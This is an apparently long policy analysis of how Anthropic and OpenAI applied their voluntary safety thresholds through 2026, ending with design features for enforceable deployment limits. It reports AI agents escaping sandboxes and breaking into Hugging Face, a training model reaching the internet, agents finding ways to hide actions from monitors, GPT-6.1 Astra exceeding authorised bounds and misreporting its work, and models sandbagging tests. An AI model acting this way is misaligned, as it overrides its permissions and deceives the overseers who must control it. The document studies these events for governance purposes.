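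Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, defends it differently. According to thezvi, he thinks specific commitments were the wrong strategy from the start and prefers aspirational goals. He was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments. The company's new Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals of this kind, and Anthropic grades itself on them. One goal was to build, by January 2027, an internal method that finds jailbreaks as well as the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October 2026. Such goals can evidently get work done, but Anthropic does not have to stop anything if it misses one.

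Defenders can also point to what Anthropic has given up. When the critic Nathan Calvin listed complaints that included the dropped pause, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied by citing strict filtering of biological questions, support for a California safety law and the delayed release of a model called Mythos (thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). These decisions involved some sacrifice, as thezvi accepts. They are evidence that the company cares about safety, but it could care and still be unable to bind itself.

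Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the commitment and $380 billion when it dropped it, but does not claim that one caused the other. The comparison shows how much more a pause might have cost by 2026. Most of that value came from expected future earnings, so the original promise would have been much harder to keep even for a company that ignored what it had already spent.

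### Redefining the threshold for automated research

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. Version 3.2 strengthened oversight somewhat by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of risk reports and requiring it to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". A model now reaches the threshold if it can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic did not say in the change log how close its models were to the threshold.

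The threshold for automated research was the most problematic. In version 3.0, a model would reach it by compressing two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 specified the rate of progress, which is harder to double because twice as much research does not necessarily produce twice as much progress.

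Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It will also consider the threshold met if overall AI progress runs at double both the rate expected without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate seen without such help, and automation is a plausible cause. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate means growth of about 81-fold, because two years' progress then happens in one.

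The company also specified how the threshold applies when AI speeds up research while something else slows it down. Suppose AI tools make progress 2.5 times as fast as it would otherwise be, but a chip shortage has cut the underlying rate to 40 percent of its old level. Overall progress is the same as before, so the threshold is not met. Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect runaway improvement, and that a steady trend gives little reason to expect it. The rule fits that purpose, but it allows AI to take over much of the research without reaching the threshold. It also makes the threshold depend on how fast research would have gone without AI tools, which nobody can observe.

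By autumn the threshold seemed close. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit, spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. In November it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI (Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration.

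METR's estimate does not show that Anthropic had reached the threshold, because it covers only one kind of task and uses a different baseline. AI was already helping a year earlier, so the increase over a rate without AI might be larger. Outsiders cannot make the comparison because Anthropic withheld many of the details. Co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this as a way to avoid giving others a guide to speeding up, and promised a report on where the company stood against its policy (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

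Anthropic may already have declared the threshold met. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written article on a Swedish news site, reports that the wording in Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing changed from "may imminently meet" to "has met" by 10 November. It also cites the Financial Times as reporting that Anthropic activated part of its policy just before the listing. Both reports need confirmation. If they are right, Anthropic declared its own trigger met at an awkward time, perhaps partly because a company can face legal claims over a misleading prospectus. The declaration alone would require an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report, but not a pause. A delay would be required only in the situations listed in Appendix A.

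Version 3.4 appears to be the latest version of the policy.

### The delay of November 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after the largest public offering on record. At the ceremony, Amodei promised that the company would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident they were safe (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, 2026). On 30 November, he announced a delay of at least six weeks in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

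Press accounts differ about what Anthropic delayed. Nolan (2026) is headlined *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, but the article describes a delay in training. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company moved pre-training, the first stage of building a model, from November to January, which means there was no model to release yet.

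| Activity | What Anthropic announced or did |
|---|---|
| Pre-training of the next-generation model | Moved from November 2026 to January 2027, or later if safety work falls short |
| Using a new frontier model for research on more capable successors | Waits 14 days after training; work on alignment, security and safety is exempt |
| Smaller-scale research | Continues |
| Models already on sale | Remain on sale |

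Several accounts support these points, including Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026), which reports that the smaller research continues. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* also mentions that the company is separately holding back the general release of some newer models until it has better classifiers. The 14-day wait is an experiment meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable successors. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days.

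Anthropic intended to use the six weeks to protect its model weights (the learned values that make up a model) from theft and to improve alignment, which means getting models to behave as their developers intend. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. The delay therefore appears to have been voluntary, not required by the thresholds.

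### What a voluntary delay can show

The six-week delay is some evidence that a listed company will sometimes slow down. Legal experts had told NPR that shareholders might press Anthropic to avoid delays that hurt the share price. Amodei argued that six weeks was substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

But Anthropic seems to have decided on the delay before it had public shareholders. Tech Trenches reports that the filing of 26 October already disclosed a decision to delay pre-training "for more than a month". The shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, though not all of the rise can be due to the delay, because index funds had to buy the stock at the close. The episode does not show what Anthropic would do if a delay made its shares fall.

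The delay also came before pre-training, when most of the model's cost was still ahead. Holding back Mythos was probably harder, because the pull to continue is strongest when a product is finished and has not yet earned anything, as the opening section describes. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had kept Mythos back from February to June 2026 and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. This is better evidence of restraint than the six weeks in November, although Anthropic apparently made this choice at the time too, rather than in advance.

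A company that chooses to delay can set the length of the delay to suit itself, and nobody can say it has failed to comply. Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, but outsiders do not know what would satisfy it. Tech Trenches adds that nobody outside the company had seen the original November date or will see training begin. Independent evaluators now work inside the company and might be able to check, but thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* reports that AI companies are not giving such evaluators the full employee-like access they promised.

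Leaving the decision open has some advantages. The 2023 policy included an autonomy trigger that Anthropic later considered too low, and a rigid rule might have stopped a harmless model. A voluntary delay can also respond to weaknesses that nobody anticipated. But it depends on the judgement of people who stand to gain from continuing, when they stand to gain most. Amodei wrote that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", but he did not specify a result that would change his mind.

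## OpenAI's Critical threshold and the Astra models

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy much like Anthropic's, requires the company to halt development of a model that reaches the "Critical" level of dangerous ability until it has worked out suitable safeguards. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that its next model, Astra, might have reached that level in hacking. It paused some of the work, strengthened its safeguards, judged them good enough and began releasing the model on 3 September.

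### The rule in 2023 and in 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded the risk from each model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, including cybersecurity. OpenAI would grade a model with and without its safeguards, and use the grade with safeguards to decide whether work could continue. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) kept only the High and Critical levels, which describe what a model can do rather than the risk that remains after safeguards.

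The definition of Critical in cybersecurity mentions zero-day exploits, which are attacks through software flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical in cybersecurity | Creates zero-day exploits of every severity "across all software projects" without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets | The same, except that the exploits need only work "in many hardened real-world critical systems" |
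| During development | Continue only if safeguards bring the risk down to "high" or below | "Halt further development" until OpenAI has specified Critical-level safeguards, which must then "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Before release | Safeguards must bring the risk down to "medium" or below | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Who decides | Leadership; the board can reverse the decision | Leadership; a board committee oversees it |
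| If a rival releases a comparable model without safeguards | No provision | OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, under conditions |

The 2025 definition changed "all" software to "many", which made the trigger more cautious because a model can meet it more easily. It is hard to imagine any model that could break into all software. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, by the blogger thezvi, had complained in 2023 that the Critical thresholds seemed too high.

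However, the requirements for releasing a model became vaguer. In 2023, a model counted as medium risk in cybersecurity if, for example, it might more than double a skilled hacker's speed at important tasks. Safeguards on a Critical model had to limit its help to users to that level. The 2025 version has no similar benchmark for "sufficiently minimize". It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't specify how unlikely such harm has to be.

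The halt is also weaker than it first appears, because it would last only until OpenAI wrote a Critical standard for safeguards, and OpenAI would decide what that standard contained. In April 2025 it had not yet written one. The company expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it did not commit to doing so. Such an update would have set the standard before OpenAI had a nearly finished model to lose.

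The 2023 version included a worked example that is close to what later happened. In it, OpenAI's staff forecast that a model will reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months. The company stops training the model until the safeguards are ready, and outside auditors check them before work continues, if qualified auditors exist.

### The clause about rivals

The 2025 framework lets OpenAI "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

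Suppose one could score safeguards out of 100 and OpenAI's standard was 90. If a rival released a comparable model at 40, OpenAI could go down to 41. If another company then released one at 20, OpenAI could go down to 21, so the least careful company would determine how far OpenAI could lower its standard. The condition about overall risk may not prevent this, because a second dangerous model adds little risk once a first is widely available. Anthropic made much the same argument when it dropped its unilateral pause. The duty to announce the change is probably the more useful restraint, since it gives critics something to object to.

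OpenAI did not say in its August and September announcements that it was using this clause for Astra. But the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders who advise on these decisions, also considers the risk from other companies' existing models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. If that changes the result, the framework does not require OpenAI to say so publicly.

### The warning of 7 August

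Several times in 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped restricted testing or training environments and reached outside systems. The most serious case was in July, when agents reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) was about Astra, a model that had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. After several days of tests, the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical ability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the framework required the slowdown.

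OpenAI acted as a precaution, on inconclusive evidence, and told the public within a day, which was more than the Department of Energy did at Yucca Mountain. But the warning came less than four weeks before the release, whereas in the 2023 example it came six months before training ended, so OpenAI had probably paid for most of Astra's development by then. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading AI company slowing a model specifically over hacking. It also reported that OpenAI would eventually release the model, so apparently only the timing was still undecided.

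### The pauses in training

On 18 August OpenAI gave more detail in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Some training and testing of Astra met the new requirements, but "a significant number of workloads" remained paused.

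Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was also moving resources towards safety. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, told reporters that the paused work would stay paused for "as long as it takes" to meet the requirements (Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). The length of the pause therefore depended on the safeguards rather than a date, which is how the framework was meant to work.

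It is less clear that the framework caused the two-week pause. In August OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra. In September it described the two weeks as following the incident. OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company, so it would have had good reason to stop and repair its systems even without a published threshold.

The most precise stopping rule in OpenAI's August account works on a much smaller scale. If the monitoring system reports a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Like the Nunn–McCurdy law for weapons programmes, the rule sets a deadline and makes stopping the default.

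### Whether OpenAI kept the halt

On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra until it had specified Critical-level safeguards, but it stopped only part of the work.

OpenAI has two reasonable defences. The first is that it did not formally designate Astra as Critical until 1 September, and its framework requires extra safeguards during development, but does not clearly require a halt, for a model that is only forecast to reach Critical. The second is that OpenAI could argue it specified the necessary standard when it announced its new security requirements, so work that met them could continue.

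The second defence makes the halt very easy to end. OpenAI was setting the requirements in the same weeks it was deciding which work they would allow. The Free Press Journal reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds. The written rule did not forbid this, and new requirements for a new kind of danger may well have been better than those written in 2025. But a company that can satisfy a threshold by writing the standard after reaching it is in much the same position as an executive who writes a stopping rule after seeing the sales figures.

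OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. Four days later, the company announced that Astra had reached Critical. The formal finding therefore did not halt any further work, but the timing does not show that OpenAI avoided the rule, since it had already been applying its strictest controls to Astra.

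### The Critical designation and the release

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explained the designation. Astra had scored 100 percent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. It might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra did far better on it than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a web file. It also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

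This evidence fits the 2025 definition better than the 2023 one, because successful attacks on a browser and an operating system support a claim about "many" protected systems but not about all software. Under both versions, a model could also reach Critical through new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, so Astra might have qualified under the old wording too.

OpenAI also concluded that its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm. Its main evidence was a comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol.

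| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused forbidden hacking requests that used jailbreaks | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the assigned task, without production safeguards | 56% | 0% |

These are large improvements, but a comparison with an earlier model does not show that the risk is low enough. About one jailbreak in twelve still got past Astra's own refusals. OpenAI relied on further layers, including separate classifiers and stricter treatment of suspicious accounts, to catch those requests. The 2025 framework commits the company to choosing an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard. Its announcement did not give one for refusals, so it does not show whether 91.5 percent was above a threshold set beforehand or just the best result available.

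The public version of Astra came with restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's most advanced hacking functions. OpenAI planned to give more defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The 2023 framework had already listed restricting a model to trusted parties as a possible safeguard, so limiting access did not circumvent the rule.

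The restriction also partly suited OpenAI's business. According to Fortune (2026), the company regards selling its models for defence against cyberattacks as a critical source of revenue. Those customers can infer from a Critical designation that the model is unusually good at finding flaws. OpenAI still had to delay the release and accept restrictions that will annoy some users, but the designation hurt its business less than it would have if the threshold had concerned a capability nobody wanted to buy.

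### The second pause and the return to training

On 20 September, a model in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of those models on 1 October.

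The framework did not clearly require this pause. When OpenAI has evidence that a safeguard isn't working as expected, it must check the information and review whether its safeguards are sufficient. The company did more than it had promised by also stopping the work. But the incident raises doubts about its earlier judgement that its training environment was secure enough. It had restarted the largest run on 28 August on that basis, and the failure came about three weeks later.

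During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software the company used, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate between tasks that should have been separate. OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses and had not found an easy way for the agents to reach the internet without its monitors detecting them. It described the new defences in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, three weeks after training resumed.

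The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a review earlier that year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes.

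### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of the model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised, or for how it reported its work to them (CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Jain described a trade-off between staying within bounds and persisting when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at persisting.

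The word "bar" suggests a criterion set in advance, and OpenAI may have had one internally, but its published framework contains nothing that specific. The framework lists following instructions reliably as one kind of evidence that a model won't cause severe harm by itself, but sets no minimum score. It also doesn't cover how honestly a model describes its work to users, except where this bears on severe harm. Jain didn't say that the model had failed a requirement of the framework either, so the public evidence suggests that OpenAI withheld it as a matter of judgement.

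On 1 September, OpenAI reported how often GPT-6 Astra tried to attack systems outside its task. It could have publicly promised then not to sell any later model that did worse on a named set of such tests. Anyone could then have seen whether GPT-6.1 Astra had failed, and OpenAI would have had more trouble releasing the next model that narrowly missed the criterion.

Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra was still a more demanding test of restraint than pausing training, because the model was apparently close to release, when the opening section's V − R is near its highest. But OpenAI kept GPT-6 Astra on sale, so it gave up only the additional revenue from a better version. Releasing an agent that exceeded its authority also risked harming OpenAI itself, shortly after public embarrassment over the same problem, and a sponsor that expects to bear much of the harm has less need of a rule to stop it.

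### Each step against the written rule

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What the 2025 framework required | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Paused Astra work that fell short of new security requirements | A halt at Critical until OpenAI specified safeguards; extra safeguards if a model was forecast to reach it | Partly kept; OpenAI set the standard as the model arrived |
| 28 August | Restarted its largest reinforcement learning run | Safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development | Met, in OpenAI's judgement |
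| 1 to 3 September | Designated Astra as Critical and began a restricted release | Safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk before release | Met, in OpenAI's judgement |
| 20 September | Stopped training its most capable models for 11 days | A review of the safeguards | Went further than required |
| 28 September | Withheld GPT-6.1 Astra | No specific minimum for staying within authorised bounds | Voluntary |

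OpenAI kept the April 2025 definition of the Critical threshold, declared that Astra met it and added safeguards. It was late in supplying the standard that those safeguards had to meet.

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI said that meeting the new standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not quantify either. The known stoppages are the two weeks over the summer and the 11 days in September. Adding them does not give the total delay, because other work continued during both, some work stayed on hold for longer, and the company has not said when it originally planned to release Astra.

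The clearest number is for monitoring, which adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored agents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, overstates this by describing it as a fifth of the machine, since the percentage does not apply to all of OpenAI's computing. Monitoring also continues after a pause ends, so in the long run it may be a larger burden than the pauses themselves.

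OpenAI also says that the September pause hurt its competitive position. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company made this claim when it proposed shared limits for the industry, and said it had paused without knowing whether other laboratories were as careful. The claim is plausible because rivals could keep working, but OpenAI has not published an estimate that anyone could check.

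### The critics' account

OpenAI presents these months as evidence that it will slow down when its protections are inadequate, while its critics say it became careful only after losing control of its agents. California sued the company in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as alleging a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". He cited 80 incidents. No court has tested these claims yet.

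The pauses are some evidence against the strongest version of the charge, because a company that cared only about growth would have kept training. But they support the narrower criticism that OpenAI made its largest pauses after security failures, not because its tests had given early warning of a threshold. Constantin notes that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. A capability threshold is of little use if the company recognises the capability only after the model has used it.

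Critics also question who was applying the framework. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, just before the decisions about Astra. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The 2023 framework had made that team responsible for running the tests and forecasting the risks. The change was an ordinary reorganisation if OpenAI's account is right, but if the report is right, OpenAI broke up the group with the most relevant experience just before it was needed.

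In 2023 thezvi warned that the framework depended on OpenAI honouring its spirit. The events of 2026 mostly support this. OpenAI's more cautious decisions, such as the 11-day stop and the withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra, went beyond what the text required, and a less cautious company could have done much less and still complied.

### The safety reviews of November

On 18 November OpenAI described a new process in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model now has to pass a safety review to move from one stage of use to the next.

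| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers who train and test it | Isolation from the live internet, and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | OpenAI's employees, for practical work | The model's own alignment, monitoring and limits built into the system |
| External deployment | Customers and the public | The same, with access for many more people |

The reviewers ask whether the protections together are enough for what the model can do and reach. The first move matters because employees can give a model access to the wider internet, the company's messages and its code. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* adds that OpenAI has built a central "control room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This makes a halt easier to carry out, but someone still has to order it.

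With reviews at fixed stages, managers can't simply forget to ask the question, but "sufficient" leaves them as much room for judgement as "sufficiently minimize" did. The arrangements for a second opinion may also have become looser. In the 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group was responsible for assessing the safeguards and sending its recommendation to the leadership. OpenAI now says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by a committee of its foundation's board. If "may" means that some decisions never reach the group, the group has less power than before.

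An earlier checkpoint could matter more than the final review, because a refusal at that point would come before the company had paid for the rest of the training run. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI argued that a company should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, an aspiration, and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice.

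Four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, have also agreed to examine OpenAI's models and systems. METR will study the alignment and monitoring of the company's largest reinforcement learning run. According to ITPro, the evaluators get access to internal material and will report their findings, but OpenAI still decides whether to continue. Their role is therefore closer to an auditor's than to that of the regulator, which could refuse to approve Biogen's drug.

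OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten Preparedness Framework by the start of December 2026. In mid-November, Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* still described the framework by its 2025 methods, automated tests backed by deeper expert assessments. OpenAI has thus trained a model, designated it Critical and sold it under a version of the framework that it had expected to update before reaching that point.

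OpenAI names a companion document from May 2026, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and not the Preparedness Framework, as its official framework under California's AI safety law. It also uses the companion document as the public summary of its safety policy under the European Union's code of practice. The two documents overlap, but the instruction to halt is in the Preparedness Framework, so it is uncertain whether a state could penalise OpenAI for ignoring that instruction.

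## What a deployment threshold for AI models would need in order to hold

A threshold for releasing an AI model is more likely to hold if it has six features, each of them missing from at least one of the earlier cases:

1. a trigger fixed together with its test
2. someone other than the developer to declare the trigger met
3. no loosening of the rule once a result is near
4. a cost for breaking the rule that exceeds the gain
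5. the same rule for rivals
6. a decision point before the largest spending

No law or voluntary commitment in force in December 2026 appears to have all six.

### A trigger fixed with its test

Suppose a developer promises not to release a model that scores above 60 on a test of dangerous ability. The model's true score, meaning its average over a very large number of tests, is 65. Each test has a standard error of 5, so a single result falls below 60 about 16 percent of the time. If the developer runs four independent tests and reports only the lowest score, the model fails only if all four scores are above 60. The probability of that is 0.84⁴, or about 50 percent, so the developer can clear a dangerous model half the time without falsifying any results.

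The rule "stop above 60" therefore means little until the developer has also fixed how many tests to run and how to combine their scores. The table adds a model with a true score of 55, which the developer should be free to release.

| What counts as the result | Chance of clearing the model at 65 | Chance of holding back the model at 55 |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 16% | 16% |
| Lowest of four | 50% | Under 0.1% |
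| Highest of four | Under 0.1% | 50% |
| Average of four | 2% | 2% |

Averaging four tests cuts the standard error to 2.5, which puts both models two standard errors from the limit. If the number of tests isn't fixed, the developer can keep testing until a reading falls below the limit. In ten tests, the model at 65 has an 82 percent chance of at least one reading below 60, much as repeated looks at a clinical trial produce false positives.

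Averaging can't correct an error that all the tests share. Suppose the testers leave out a software tool that would have raised the model's average score from 57 to 65. One test then clears the model 73 percent of the time, and the average of four tests clears it 88 percent of the time, so more testing makes the wrong answer look more certain. The developer therefore also has to specify the tools, the time and any extra training that testers may give the model.

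Developers learn what is in a fixed test, which seriously weakens it. They can train a model to do badly on those questions while it keeps the underlying ability, or the questions can leak into the training data by accident. An outsider could keep the questions secret and replace them for each model before anyone has seen that model's results. The limit and the scoring method would stay the same. But the new questions may be harder or easier than the last set, so somebody has to check that a score at the limit still indicates the same level of ability.

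### Someone other than the developer to declare it met

Since October 2026, six employees of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, have worked inside Anthropic with company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can insist on removing only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much, it can object publicly without revealing the removed material.

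Other evaluators have weaker rights. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes three levels of access, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators at the middle level see less but can publish freely. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. It wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish their conclusions instead. The company compares this to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect (Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). The main difference is that a bank examiner works for an authority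 that can give the bank orders. METR, an outside evaluator, can tell the public that a model is dangerous, but Anthropic can still release it.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, lacks independence, and has only authority that Anthropic could take back. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic's own test of independence mostly covers financial ties, such as whether an evaluator holds shares in the company. On staffing, a security executive quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* expects six people to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents.

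METR has partly answered the doubts about its independence by reporting in November that Anthropic's public risk report had understated how fast AI was speeding up the company's work. More money could solve the staffing problem. Access that Anthropic can revoke is harder to excuse, because an evaluator is most useful when the company would like it to leave. Anthropic could reduce this problem by signing a multi-year contract with METR and naming METR in its policy as the body that declares a threshold met. Releasing a model against METR's finding would then openly breach that policy rather than being a difference of opinion.

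### No loosening once a result is near

A developer that can amend its rule at any time can amend it to fit the result. One way to prevent this would be to let stricter rules apply immediately but looser ones only to models whose training begins at least six months after the change. Anthropic's late change to its security standard would not have applied to Claude Opus 4 under this system.

Of the existing rules, California's law comes closest to making a deployment threshold hold. It requires a large developer that changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it doesn't delay the change.

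A rule can turn out to be mistaken, and a developer might then have to withhold a harmless model for months. In such cases, an outside body could grant a written exception for one named model. The rule would still apply to later models, and everyone could see that the developer had needed an exception. The body should not be one of the model's customers, because the Pentagon's record with certifications suggests that it would grant too many exceptions if it wanted the product.

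### A cost for breaking the rule

A developer that cares only about its own returns keeps its threshold when

*q*(*F* + *L*) > *G*

where *q* is the chance that someone proves the breach, *F* is the penalty, *L* is the business lost through damaged trust, and *G* is what the developer gains by releasing the model now instead of waiting. The harm to other people does not appear, except so far as the developer expects to pay for it through *F* or *L*.

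Suppose the developer has a turnover of $20 billion and faces a fine of 3 percent, or $600 million. It would also lose $400 million from customers who no longer trust it. The release is public, but proving that the model was over the limit is harder, so *q* is 50 percent. The expected cost of a breach is then $500 million. If finishing the safeguards takes three months and postpones $300 million of profit, the developer waits.

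With a fine of $1 million, the expected cost falls to about $200 million, nearly all of it from lost trust, and the developer releases the model. A small fine can still matter if it comes with a public finding that damages the company's reputation. But nobody knows how large *L* is. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, reports that some people lost trust in Anthropic when it dropped its pause commitment. Nine months later, investors still bought its shares in the largest public offering on record. This is only weak evidence that *L* is small, because openly changing a policy is less damaging than breaking one.

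Heavier penalties also make a developer less willing to admit that it has reached a threshold. Anthropic criticized its own former policy on these grounds, arguing that the company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause. In the formula, hiding a result lowers *q*. The penalty for hiding a result should therefore be larger than the penalty for admitting it and releasing the model anyway. Giving evaluators access to the raw results also helps. If this raises *q* to 90 percent, the expected cost of a breach in the example rises to $900 million.

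### The same rule for rivals

Waiting costs the developer $300 million if no customers leave in the meantime. If a rival is selling a comparable model, some will leave for good. Suppose this raises the cost to $1 billion. If the rival also stops, the cost falls again, but how much the developer could gain by breaking the rule depends on what the rival would do next.

| What the rival does | Gain from breaking the threshold | With *q* at 50% (expected cost $500m) | With *q* at 90% (expected cost $900m) |
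|---|---|---|---|
| Sells its own model regardless | $1,000m | Broken | Broken |
| Waits, but releases as soon as the developer does | $300m | Kept | Kept |
| Waits whatever the developer does | $800m | Broken | Kept |

If a rival would respond to the developer's release by immediately releasing its own model, the developer has little to gain, since the two would soon be competing for the same customers. Modest penalties are enough in this case, but one release ends the restraint for everyone. If the rival would keep waiting, the developer can also take the rival's customers, who in the example are worth $500 million in business on top of the $300 million. Binding rivals by law can therefore make cheating more attractive unless the law is also well enforced.

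In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed shared industry limits on how far AI systems can surpass people. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The proposal builds on a 22 November essay in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for shared measures of progress (Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026)).

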